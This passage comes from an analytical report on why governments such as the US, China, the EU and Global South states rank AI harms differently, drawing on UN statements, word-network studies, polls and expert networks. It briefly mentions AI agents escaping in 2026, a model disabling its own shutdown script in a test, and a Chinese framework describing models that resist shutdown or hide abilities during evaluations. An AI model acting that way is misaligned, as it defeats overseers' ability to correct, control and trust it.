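China's influence also makes the statements harder to interpret. Zambia's ambassador spoke in Geneva for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, through which Beijing offers help to developing countries. She urged governments to keep supply chains stable and not to impose unilateral economic measures that violate international law. Zambia has some interest in this, but American chip controls hurt China far more. The statement also asked countries to share their risk assessment tools and safety test data, which would help Zambia more than China.

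### One label, different interests

The Gulf states often side with the Global South on AI, but they have money, energy and computing power that most of its members lack. Saudi Arabia's minister complained in Geneva that two countries hold 90% of the world's computing power, which matches the UN panel's figures for the United States and China. He also described Saudi plans to reach 6 gigawatts of capacity within a few years. The minister from the United Arab Emirates said 70% of people there use AI and that his country was investing in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America.

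The Gulf states would therefore gain from a world with three or four centres of computing power instead of two. Malawi might gain very little, because it would still be a customer. Its minister listed an unreliable electricity supply, poor connections, expensive devices and low foreign investment among his country's problems, and buying chips would not solve those. A global fund for cheap computing power could help Malawi a great deal. The same fund might be either a large customer for a Gulf company that sells computing power or a subsidised competitor to it.

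India is in a different position. It has its own AI developers, and health workers there have used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The United Nations panel attributes this success partly to an existing care network that could treat the patients the software identified. In a country without eye clinics, the same software would identify people who are going blind, but they could not get treatment there. India can therefore benefit quickly from better access to models, while poorer countries may need clinics, power lines and teachers first.

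Governments also mean different things by sovereignty. Lesotho's deputy prime minister wanted open software and models so that small states could pay less and depend less on foreign suppliers. Mali's minister, speaking for a military government, claimed a sovereign right to collect, store and analyse the nation's data. That could protect Malians from foreign companies, but it could also help the government watch them. In this respect, Mali's position may have more in common with Beijing's concern for regime security than with Lesotho's concern about cost.

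Some of the more digitally connected states are also more interested in security. Bahrain's minister said his country was leading exploratory work on a global treaty about AI risks. Bahrain has moved about 85% of its government's computing to the cloud, so a serious cyberattack could disable much of the state. A government that still keeps its records on paper is less vulnerable to such an attack for now.

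### Is catastrophic risk a rich-world worry?

Critics of the focus on catastrophe argue that it takes attention away from people AI is already harming. In eleven countries of the Global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. A ministry with few technical staff can do something about that, but it has no power over a laboratory in California. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has gone further and said that Africa should not discuss AI while so many of its people lack electricity. In this view, AI safety can wait until countries have met more basic needs.

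Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs already affect African countries, so governments can't treat them as distant problems. They also doubt that a government must choose between safety and growth, and suggest that large technology companies encourage the idea because it suits them. Both replies are reasonable, but the first justifies only the kind of safety work that the critics already support, and doesn't show that a poor country should worry about an AI-made pandemic.

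A better argument is that poorer countries would suffer more from a catastrophe. The case is clearest for cyberattacks. The United Nations panel finds the Global South "disproportionately vulnerable" to the misuse of AI because it is less able to withstand attacks and limit the damage. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos to find and repair flaws in their software. Everyone else had to wait for the repairs. Kenya now offers 22,000 government services to 13 million people through a single online platform, so one successful attack could do a lot of harm.

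Safeguards are also weaker in the languages that many of these countries use. The panel reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Developers' tests may also miss local kinds of crime, such as a mobile-money scam in East Africa.

The argument about pandemics depends more on what AI can do. An engineered pathogen would spread beyond the country where someone made it, and it would probably kill more people where hospitals are few and vaccines arrive late. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the Geneva meeting that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the panel is unsure how much AI raises the danger.

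Some people in the Global South do take these dangers seriously. The panel includes scientists from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, India and Uganda, and warns in its report that AI could lead to catastrophic outcomes. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs it, said that the risks to societies, security and "our species" were too high (United Nations (2026)). Among governments, Eswatini's prime minister told the Geneva meeting that AI systems must not determine their own growth outside clear human authority. Qatar's minister said that the dangers of insecure models cross borders.

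Some people in the Global South also worry about catastrophic risk, but few governments there give it priority. Their lack of power over foreign laboratories explains only part of this. Any government can easily ask for stronger safety rules in a UN speech, but most used their few minutes to ask for money, skills and computing power instead.

Their position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is better evidence of their priorities because it means accepting a greater risk of one harm to reduce another. These models are one of the best remedies for exclusion because a government can adapt them to local languages and keep sensitive data in the country, and no foreign company or government can switch them off. But they are also easier to misuse, as Chinese officials have recognised.

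Lesotho, Pakistan and the Group of Friends all called for more open models. Namibia's minister wanted them too, as long as they didn't compromise safety, but she didn't say what should happen when a model is both useful and dangerous. In effect, these governments accept some extra risk of misuse in return for depending less on foreign suppliers. This is a reasonable choice while open models can do only limited damage, but it will become harder to defend as the models improve, because a model that lets Lesotho stop relying on an American supplier could also help criminals break into its banks.

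## Do measurements confirm that the rankings differ?

Measurements only partly confirm that the rankings differ. Researchers have counted words in official texts, polled the public, coded news articles and compared national strategies, and the UN has asked governments directly about their priorities. Most of these methods show large differences between countries. But they mostly measure how much attention a subject gets, and a government can talk about a harm constantly without giving anything up to prevent it.

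### Word networks in official texts

Guo and Zhang made the most ambitious attempt to measure how the three largest AI powers differ. They collected laws, executive orders and strategies from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a 15-word window along each text, one word at a time, and recorded which words appeared in it together. It linked two words if they shared windows more often than chance would predict. This produced a network of about fifty words for each power, which they analysed with three main measures.

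A word's degree centrality is the share of the other words in the network that it is linked to. In the EU network, "high_risk" (the underscore makes the program treat the phrase as one word) is linked to 18 of the other 49 words, so it scores 0.367. Guo and Zhang take a high score to mean that a government puts the word at the centre of the problem.

Eigenvector centrality also reflects how well connected a word's neighbours are. For example, "notified_body", the EU's term for an outside organisation that checks products, has only six links, but it belongs to a tight group of words about certification. It scores 0.451, while "ai_system", with 16 links, scores 0.045. Guo and Zhang use this measure to find the procedures through which a government exercises power.

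Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. Suppose a text has 1,000 windows, with "safety" in 100 of them and "health" in 50. By chance, the two words would share five windows. If they share 25, five times as many, the score is log₂ 5, or 2.32. Guo and Zhang then divide this by 5.32, the highest score that two words sharing 25 windows could reach, and get 0.44. On this normalised scale, 1 means the words always appear together and 0 means they appear together only as often as chance predicts.

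| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with the most links (degree centrality) | "high_risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Word with the best-connected links (eigenvector centrality) | "conformity_assessment" (0.455) | "education" (0.437) | "generated content" (0.484) |
| Words nearest to "safety" or *anquan* (normalised mutual information) | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

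Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify before sale. The United States, they say, treats it as a system whose performance engineers should improve and whose harms each sector manages for itself, while China treats it as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. They argue that the three powers therefore use the same words to regulate different things, which they call "structural incommensurability". Officials can read each other's texts and sincerely want to cooperate, but "safety" triggers a different procedure in each place, and no rule exists for converting the results of one into those of another. In their view, this is why governments fail to coordinate, and technical adjustments won't fix it.

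### How much the word networks can show

Some of these results fit the laws. Chinese regulators concentrate on what chatbots tell the public, and the EU requires companies to assess products before selling them. But several of the figures are much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

The American result for "safety" is the weakest. "Robustness" falls in only 15 of roughly 2,000 American windows. Because the window is 15 words wide and moves one word at a time, a single mention of a word falls in 15 windows, so "robustness" apparently appears about once in the American texts. The same is true of "reliability". The formula gives high scores to rare words that happen to appear near "safety". In the invented text above, a word that appeared in just one window, together with "safety", would score 0.33. The finding that Washington sees safety as an engineering property may therefore rest on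 a sentence or two. The European result is much stronger, since "health" appears in 975 windows, partly because the AI Act often lists health, safety and fundamental rights together. The Chinese result falls in between, with about nine mentions of "stability".

The windows also seem to span more of the original text than their word count suggests. The published figures imply that the EU texts contained about 7,400 words when the program measured them, and 1,207 of those, or about one in six, were "ai_system". A law would not repeat a phrase that often, so the program must have removed most ordinary words first. Two words in the same window could therefore be several sentences apart in the original.

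Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node" in the Chinese network. It has 14 links, but so does "safety" in both the EU and American networks. *Anquan* comes first in China only because the other Chinese words have fewer links. Guo and Zhang also describe it as a bridge between technical and political terms. Their appendix reports betweenness centrality, which measures bridging by how often a word lies on the shortest path between two others. *Anquan* scores 0.051, far below the Chinese words for research and development (0.298) and algorithm (0.286), and below "safety" in the EU network (0.093).

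The choice of documents matters even more than the arithmetic. Trump has since revoked Executive Order 14110, so the American network partly describes a policy that no longer exists. "Right" has 18 links in the American texts and 15 in the European ones, and "privacy" has 17. Reading these scores as priorities would imply that the United States cares more about rights than the European Union does. Guo and Zhang's list of American words omits China, weapons, cyberattacks and competition, the current administration's main concerns. Guo and Zhang name only a few of their documents, so other researchers can't easily check how much the revoked order affects the result.

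The three powers' texts are also different kinds of documents. The AI Act is largely a product law, so we would expect it to discuss health and conformity assessment. An executive order gives instructions to agencies, so it is likely to list sectors such as education, employment and finance. "Finance" appears only six times in all the American texts, yet it has one of the highest eigenvector scores, probably because it appears in such lists. A fairer test would compare laws with laws, or measure several documents from the same government to see how much they vary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did something similar to the latter for the United States and found very different emphases in two official texts four years apart.

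Even with a perfect collection of texts, word proximity could show which ideas officials connect but not which one they would sacrifice. "Safety must come before innovation" and "innovation must come before safety" contain the same words at the same distances. Centrality has a similar problem, since "notified_body" is near the top of the EU network even though most of the high-risk uses on the AI Act's list, including hiring, don't need an outside assessor.

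The claim that the three powers govern different objects is too strong. The AI Act and Biden's order both singled out models by the number of computing operations used to train them, with thresholds only a factor of ten apart, so the EU and the United States were regulating the same kind of model. The EU also governs two very different objects, hiring software and frontier models, under the same act. Guo and Zhang further argue that their finding undermines explanations based on rivalry, because rivals must compete over a single asset. But the United States and China can compete for chips and customers however their laws define safety.

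A weaker version of the argument still holds. A negotiator who hears "AI safety" should ask which tests or penalties it leads to. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that enforcement may fall short of the ideal described in official texts, and that their study leaves out the Global South and smaller powers.

### What governments told the UN

Before the Global Dialogue in July 2026, the UN asked governments, companies, researchers, civil society groups and individuals to state their priorities, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's agency for digital technologies, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first.

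This looks like clear evidence that governments fear exclusion most, but much depends on the question. The questionnaire listed seven themes from the UN resolution that created the Dialogue:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- interoperability, meaning how well different countries' rules work together
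- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

It asked which of these "reflect your priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", and let respondents choose up to four. A government could choose both capacity-building and safety without saying which mattered more to it. "First" presumably means that more respondents in a group chose that theme than any other. The press release gives no percentages, so the margin could be large or only a few submissions.

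The themes are also mostly goals and remedies rather than harms. A government worried about biased hiring software could reasonably choose safety, human rights, accountability or social implications, so that worry would be split between four answers, while a government worried about exclusion had a more obvious choice. The wording also invited respondents to name work they planned to do themselves. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, said in its submission that its selection reflected what it could contribute. A ministry in a poor country might fear AI-made pathogens and still choose capacity-building, because it can run a training programme but can't inspect an AI laboratory in California.

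Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. So the groups that put safety first probably include many people from developing countries, whose governments put capacity first. Governments and citizens within the South may disagree, and the usual contrast between a safety-minded North and a development-minded South may hide this. But this is only a guess, because the published summary doesn't break the answers down by both region and type of respondent.

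We can learn little about the great powers from the consultation. The UN has 193 member states, and in a simple count a small island's submission counts as much as China's, so a majority of governments could put capacity-building first even if the United States and the European Union both disagreed. The United States also largely stayed away from the Dialogue, as Aneja and Gupta note.

Later statements are at least consistent with the result. After the Geneva meeting, the two diplomats who chaired it listed four areas where they saw governments converging. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (UN ODET), gives these as AI's promise for development, gaps in capacity, human rights (especially the protection of children), and international cooperation. Safety was not a separate item, although it was one of the meeting's main themes.

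At the General Assembly in September, governments again asked for access to AI and a say in its rules. By then the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". Pakistan apparently wants both safety and access, and a questionnaire that allows four answers can't show which it would choose if it had to.

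### Worried publics and their governments

Public opinion gives a very different picture from government policy. The polling company GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets in July and August 2025, and published the results for Generation Z, its youngest adults, in 2026. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives the share who consider the dangers of AI a "very serious" global problem:

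| Country | "Very serious" | What the government does or asks for |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | Puts the race with China first and avoids binding federal rules for developers |
| India | 40% | Asks for capacity and more decisions at the UN |
| South Africa | 39% | Has one of the more cautious AI strategies in Africa |
| Kenya | 34% | Asks for affordable computing and a common safety baseline |
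| Germany | 24% | Applies the EU's AI Act |
| France | 18% | Applies the EU's AI Act |
| China | 13% | Makes companies test chatbots before release, mainly for content |

Young people in the United States and India are about three times as likely as young people in China to be very worried. Yet China's government regulates chatbots more strictly than the other two governments do.

Another survey found much the same contrast between the United States and China. Morning Consult surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of 19 markets for *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asking whether AI was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country. Fear was second-highest in the United States and second-lowest in China. South Africa was again near the top.

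The survey results are less consistent for Europe. Morning Consult found that people in developed countries were generally more fearful, with exceptions including Japan and South Korea, whereas GlobeScan found young people in France, Italy and Sweden among the least concerned. Age could explain the difference, since Morning Consult found that older people were warier in both the United States and China. The surveys' different questions could also explain it, because people may see AI as a threat to jobs in their own country without considering it a very serious problem for the world.

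The Chinese figures need particular caution. Morning Consult warns that its question about threats to the country might draw more confident answers from Chinese respondents. Some may also hesitate to tell a pollster that a technology their government promotes is dangerous. Both surveys predate the alarm over Mythos and the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026, so levels of concern may have changed since.

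One reason the public might worry less about AI where the state regulates it more is that people may feel safer if they think somebody is in charge. Morning Consult found more fear of AI in countries where people trusted technology companies less. It also cites research showing that people who distrust the companies but trust the government are more likely to want strict regulation. Chinese citizens might feel safer because the state supervises chatbots, and Americans less safe because their government mostly doesn't. But this can't explain much of the variation. Poland and Italy are both subject to the AI Act, yet 31% of young Poles are very worried, compared with 13% of young Italians. Italy's regulator was also the one that blocked ChatGPT in 2023.

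Governments and citizens may also have different dangers in mind, so low public worry doesn't rule out a very worried government. Neither survey included a question about which harm people feared. GlobeScan suggests that many young people are thinking about jobs, which have little to do with the American government's fear of losing to China. The difference is even clearer in China, where the party worries about what chatbots might lead the public to think and do. A student who gets an accurate but forbidden answer about party history has no reason to report AI as a danger.

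Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited public comments on AI risks. They found that none of the three made much effort to reach a diverse public, and that much of what people wrote did not make it into policy.

Politicians also don't need to please everyone. Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans or independents, according to Morning Consult, so a Republican president who plays down the dangers is closer to the views of his own voters than to those of the country as a whole. And a government may share its citizens' worries but refuse to act alone because a rival could take the lead.

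### News coverage and national strategies

The party difference also appears in the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 31,252 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o picked out the articles that described effects of AI, summarised the negative effects and sorted them into categories from an existing list of AI risks.

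Socioeconomic and environmental risks, a category that includes lost jobs and inequality, received the most coverage overall. They made up a clearly smaller share of coverage in India and Israel than in the other four countries. Within the United States, left-leaning outlets also wrote most about these risks, but right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use. This split resembles the change from Biden's order to Trump's. A country's apparent ranking can therefore change when its government does, even if the technology and the public stay the same.

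The study includes neither China nor any EU country, so it can't test their rankings. It also leaves out articles in Hindi, Hebrew and Afrikaans. Paywalls and dead links kept Allaham and colleagues from collecting more than four-fifths of the articles they had identified, so the sample favours free news sites. Editors choose stories partly for their novelty, so a harm that hasn't yet happened may get less coverage than its importance deserves.

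If the American, European and Chinese approaches were as distinct as Guo and Zhang suggest, we might expect other countries to line up behind them. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, tested this in 2026 with the latest national AI strategies of 56 countries. They scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then grouped countries whose scores were similar, and found four groups that don't match the familiar blocs:

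| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, with emphasis on climate and data | United States, Britain, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, leaning towards ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced, leaning towards the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Estonia, Singapore |
| Little emphasis on any theme | Finland, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

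The table is a good reason not to sort the world into three camps, but it doesn't show that Italy ranks harms as the United States does, because its themes describe what governments want from AI and how they want to manage it. "Regulation" could mean rules against deepfakes, bioweapons or political dissent, and none of the eight themes is national security. France and Italy are in different groups even though the same AI Act binds both, so a country's strategy can be a poor guide to its law. Governments also write strategies partly to attract investment, which may be why all thirteen African strategies that Iluobe and Selvan studied strongly emphasize development.

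Antoine and Chalmers point out that the result depends on which document represents a country. They used the AI Action Plan of July 2025 for the United States. Using the White House's shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere on the map.

### The missing measurement

The United States and China differ in every comparison here that includes both, whether researchers studied official vocabulary, public fears or national strategies. The UN consultation and the General Assembly speeches both support the view that most governments put access and capacity first. But the methods also show that a country doesn't have one fixed view of AI, since the results change with the document, the party in power and whether researchers ask officials or citizens.

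None of the methods strictly measures a ranking of harms, because none makes a government choose between harms. A researcher could get closer by giving officials from many countries the same choices, such as whether they would accept a six-month delay in getting a new model if it halved the risk of a major cyberattack, or give foreign inspectors access to their data centres in return for cheap computing power. Officials might still answer strategically, but they would have to give something up.

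Until someone does this, real decisions, such as Trump's cut to the proposed testing period, are better evidence than any of the scores. But there are too few such decisions to analyze statistically, and most developing countries have not yet had the power to make comparable ones.

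## Why do governments see different dangers in the same technology?

Governments rank AI harms differently for several reasons. The positions of the United States and China in the AI race explain much of how they treat each other, while China's political system explains what Beijing polices at home. Legal tradition shapes how a government responds to a harm more than which harm it ranks first. A harm that a government has just suffered, or narrowly avoided, can move up its ranking within weeks. Governments also voice some fears partly because doing so is useful to them.

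Each of these explanations makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the AI race | The United States and China resemble each other more than they resemble their allies | The two leaders differ sharply, or a ranking changes while the race does not |
| Type of regime | Authoritarian governments put their own survival first, and democracies put citizens' rights first | Two democracies have very different rankings |
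| Legal and administrative tradition | A ranking survives a change of government | A new leader overturns it |
| Exposure to harm | Governments put first the harms that have hit them hardest | Two equally exposed governments rank the same harm differently |
| Strategic talk | Governments voice a fear when it helps their trade or diplomacy | A government acts on the fear at its own expense |

### Leaders and followers in the race

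The United States and China resemble each other in how they treat outsiders. Washington restricts exports of AI chips, and Beijing has proposed restricting exports of its best models. Unlike the EU, neither requires developers to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The London think tank Chatham House argues that the United States has no reason to limit its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them by itself. It also argues that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. According to the survey study *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in both countries are less willing than others to accept international governance of AI.

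Being behind in the AI race also helps explain which dangers some governments see. Middle powers worry about losing access to the best models, and Chatham House thinks this has made them less willing to adopt strict rules. Britain's Labour government, for example, promised to regulate AI when it came to power but then concentrated on attracting American investment.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary saw no conflict between the agreement and the chip controls. He said that America's technological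 lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. We would expect two leaders who fear each other to agree on a rule that weakens neither of them and to keep competing.

The United States and China resemble each other much less in the rules they set for their own companies. At the same gathering, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Beijing makes companies test their chatbots before release, and Washington has no similar requirement. The race doesn't explain changes over time very well either. The United States was ahead of China both before and after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, so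 its lead doesn't explain why federal policy stopped addressing discrimination.

### What a regime has to protect

China's testing rules are the best evidence that the type of regime matters. A party that can't lose an election has more to fear from a chatbot that undermines its account of history than an elected government does. Guo and Zhang likewise tie security in Chinese AI policy to social stability and control of information.

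Whether a government is democratic or authoritarian explains other differences poorly. The United States and the EU's member states are nearly all democracies, yet discrimination by hiring software is a central concern of EU law and has almost vanished from American federal policy. Authoritarian governments also differ among themselves. African governments of every political type wrote strategies that put development first.

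Regime type is most useful for explaining whether a government counts criticism of itself as an AI harm. It is less useful for explaining why governments fear exclusion from AI. Some poor authoritarian governments may need economic growth to survive, so exclusion would threaten the regime as well as the economy. But democratic governments that fail to deliver growth also lose power, so this threat does not distinguish one type of regime from another.

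### Tradition and the American reversal

Officials tend to apply existing laws to new technology. The EU extended its product certification system to hiring software, and China extended its algorithm filing system to chatbots. The US government, which had no licensing law for AI models, used export controls against Fable 5.

An institution's mandate can also affect which dangers it notices. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that American defence and security bodies tend to describe AI in terms of enemies, while civilian departments treat it more as a risk to manage. One advisory commission on national security mentioned China 696 times in its 2019 report. Most staff at these bodies keep their jobs when the president changes, so we might expect the American ranking of AI harms to stay much the same.

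National tradition can't determine how a government ranks the harms of AI, because a president can overturn it quickly. Within months of Trump's return to office in 2025, his administration had largely dropped discrimination and disinformation from its list of AI harms, though the constitution, the courts and most of the civil servants were the same as before.

Party politics was a less convincing explanation before Trump's second term. His first administration issued an order on trustworthy AI in 2020 that sounded much like ordinary risk management. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered whether the president's politics affected how officials described AI, but found the evidence inconclusive. Their texts were written before the sharper break in Trump's second term.

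But Trump only partly reversed Biden's approach. His administration dropped the concern about discrimination but kept the concern about foreign enemies. Both presidents restricted chip sales to China, and the government still tests models for biological and cyber risks.

How easily a government's ranking can be changed also depends on its legal form. Biden's ranking rested on an executive order, which Trump could cancel in a day with a signature. The EU's ranking rests on a law, and delaying even part of it took about eight months and required a proposal from the Commission and agreement between the Parliament and the member states.

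National visions of AI may also become harder to change over time. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes earlier research by Bareis and Katzenbach on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but their plans for it differed. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that such visions create a "lock-in", because governments that have invested heavily need returns and have promises to keep. This theory fits the American commitment to winning the AI race, which has lasted through several presidents. It explains governments' views of harms less well, because nobody loses an investment when a government stops worrying about biased software.

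### Harms that have already happened

Recent experience explains some of the fastest changes. The White House complained about "speculative risks" only four months before it issued its order on AI and cyberattacks, and the alarm over Mythos came in between. The regime and legal tradition hadn't changed in that time, and the United States was still in the lead. Bahrain's government has moved most of its computing to the cloud, so its interest in a treaty on AI risks also makes sense.

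Governments seem to respond much more to damage they have seen than to damage they are vulnerable to. Exposure alone does not explain their priorities, since employers use hiring software in both the United States and the European Union, yet Washington and Brussels worry about it to different degrees. Developing countries are poorly equipped to survive cyberattacks and pandemics, but fewer of them give these threats priority than their vulnerability would suggest.

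Governments' views of AI's dangers don't reliably reflect voters' worries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* finds that people's views on regulating AI depend less on ideology than on how risky, unpredictable and personally relevant they think the technology is. They generally prefer safety to innovation and public authority to self-regulation by companies. Of the approaches the study considers, the American one fits these preferences worst, even among American respondents.

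### Fears that are useful to voice

In his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry responded by warning about "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the proposals a "Cold War playbook" (ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026)). The Chinese government had an obvious interest in rejecting an argument for chip controls. Amodei had an interest in making it, because the controls hold back his company's Chinese competitors, but neither side's interest is evidence of whether AI development is too fast.

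The United States and China each accuse the other of a harm that only the accused country would bear the burden of fixing. According to the same report, Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the capabilities of American models, and Beijing accuses the United States of trying to build a monopoly.

Some strategic talk is meant for the audience at home. After the September summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and said that the two countries had agreed to use Trump's new name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council instead announced an "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless, but it shows that two governments can describe the same dialogue differently for different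 audiences.

A government can benefit from voicing a fear and still hold it sincerely. Malawi's minister stood to gain by complaining about the AI divide in front of possible donors, but his country does lack reliable electricity. The best test of sincerity is whether a government will sacrifice anything to reduce the harm. The American government's fear of cyberattacks is real by that test, because its hold on Anthropic's models hurt a leading American company. China has sacrificed much less so far over its concern about loss of control.

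### Why uncertainty widens the gap

Governments have more room to disagree about harms that haven't yet happened on a large scale. An inspector can compare how often hiring software rejects men and women, but there is no record of AI-made pandemics to study.

Weak evidence doesn't settle such disagreements, even when both sides reason correctly from the same result. Suppose one official thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model is dangerous, and another thinks there is a 30% chance. A laboratory then gets a test result that is twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, each official should double the odds of danger. The first moves to about 2% and the second to about 46%, so they are further apart than before. If the result were a thousand times as likely for a dangerous model, they would end up at about 91%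 and 99.8%, and would probably both act.

Most evidence about extreme risks is fairly weak. When a model disables its own shutdown script in a test, officials may disagree about whether it is an early case of loss of control or a badly designed test. According to Chatham House, companies run most evaluations themselves and have commercial reasons to keep the results private. Officials who can't settle the question from evidence tend to rely on their ministry's existing concerns or on what suits their country's industry.

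Better evidence would not resolve every disagreement. Researchers have documented discrimination by algorithms for years, but the American and European governments still disagree about how much it matters and what the state should do about it, and measuring the software cannot settle those questions.

### Can experts bring governments together?

Uncertainty also gives governments a reason to ask experts, and this could bring them closer. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, calls a network of such experts an "epistemic community". Its members have recognised expertise and share four things:

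- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a practical policy aim

Leaders who don't understand a technical problem turn to experts, who interpret it and help them work out their own interests. If the experts then gain posts in ministries and international bodies, their view can last after the original leaders have gone. When the same network of experts advises several governments, those governments may come to want similar things.

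Nuclear arms control is an encouraging precedent. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so the theories and models of a group of American experts shaped their expectations. These ideas became an international understanding of how to control the weapons. The parallel with AI is imperfect because everyone already knew what a nuclear bomb could do to a city.

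AI safety researchers meet only part of Haas's definition. Western and Chinese scientists have signed joint statements on catastrophic risk, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that most of the technical texts they studied treated humanity as being at risk. But other experts have very different fears. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees regulation as the danger, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harm to marginalised people. Their comparison shows that a government can find articulate people to support almost any ranking, though they analyse only one text from each source and so can't show how many experts belong to each camp.

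The *International AI Safety Report* was the most ambitious attempt to give governments a common account of the risks. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired a group of about a hundred experts, and thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers. The report covered weapons, cyberattacks, bias, lost jobs and the AI divide. The group made no policy recommendations, so it lacked the common policy aim that Haas's definition requires. The report found that experts disagreed about loss of control, with some considering it implausible and others likely.

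The report's description of the risks has spread further than agreement about priorities. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice, which is the kind of route into policy that Haas describes. In Beijing, TC260's latest framework describes models that resist shutdown or hide their abilities during tests, in terms similar to those Western safety researchers use. It's hard to know how much of this is due to the report, since Chinese officials can read the same research. But Trump revoked Biden's order the same month the report came out.

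National AI safety institutes were supposed to give this expertise a permanent place in government. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and others followed, including Japan, Singapore and Canada. An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco a year later. Kenya was the only African member, and China was not a member. In 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept testing models for dangerous capabilities. Perhaps the experts had made themselves hard to replace, as Haas would expect, or perhaps the tests survived because they served national security.

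Haas expected politics to limit what experts could do. He argued that the influence of expert networks still depends on the distribution of power between states, and one of the studies he introduces found that experts could agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl". AI safety may have been such a matter in early 2023, but by 2026 presidents were negotiating over it. Existing research is also a poor guide to how often experts fail in cases like this. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that most studies of expert networks examine single cases and concentrate on scientists.

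Experts who speak for humanity have a further disadvantage. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on Buzan and Wæver's earlier argument that people identify more durably with states than with humanity, partly because a state has a clear rival. An official can therefore fully accept a scientist's warnings about a dangerous model and still conclude that her country needs to build it first.

### How far the rankings can move

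The American ranking is the easiest to change, because so much of it depends on who is president. A new president could put discrimination back on the list of harms as quickly as Trump removed it. The priority of beating China would probably be much harder to change, since both parties have supported it.

China's concern with political stability is unlikely to weaken while the Communist Party rules. But Beijing could add tests for cyberattacks or pathogens while keeping all its content rules, so it can give extreme risks higher priority without lowering any other. The EU can change its deadlines more easily than its list of harms. In the Global South, exclusion will probably remain the top concern until more countries have the computing power and skills they need, though governments that put more services online will have more reason to fear cyberattacks.

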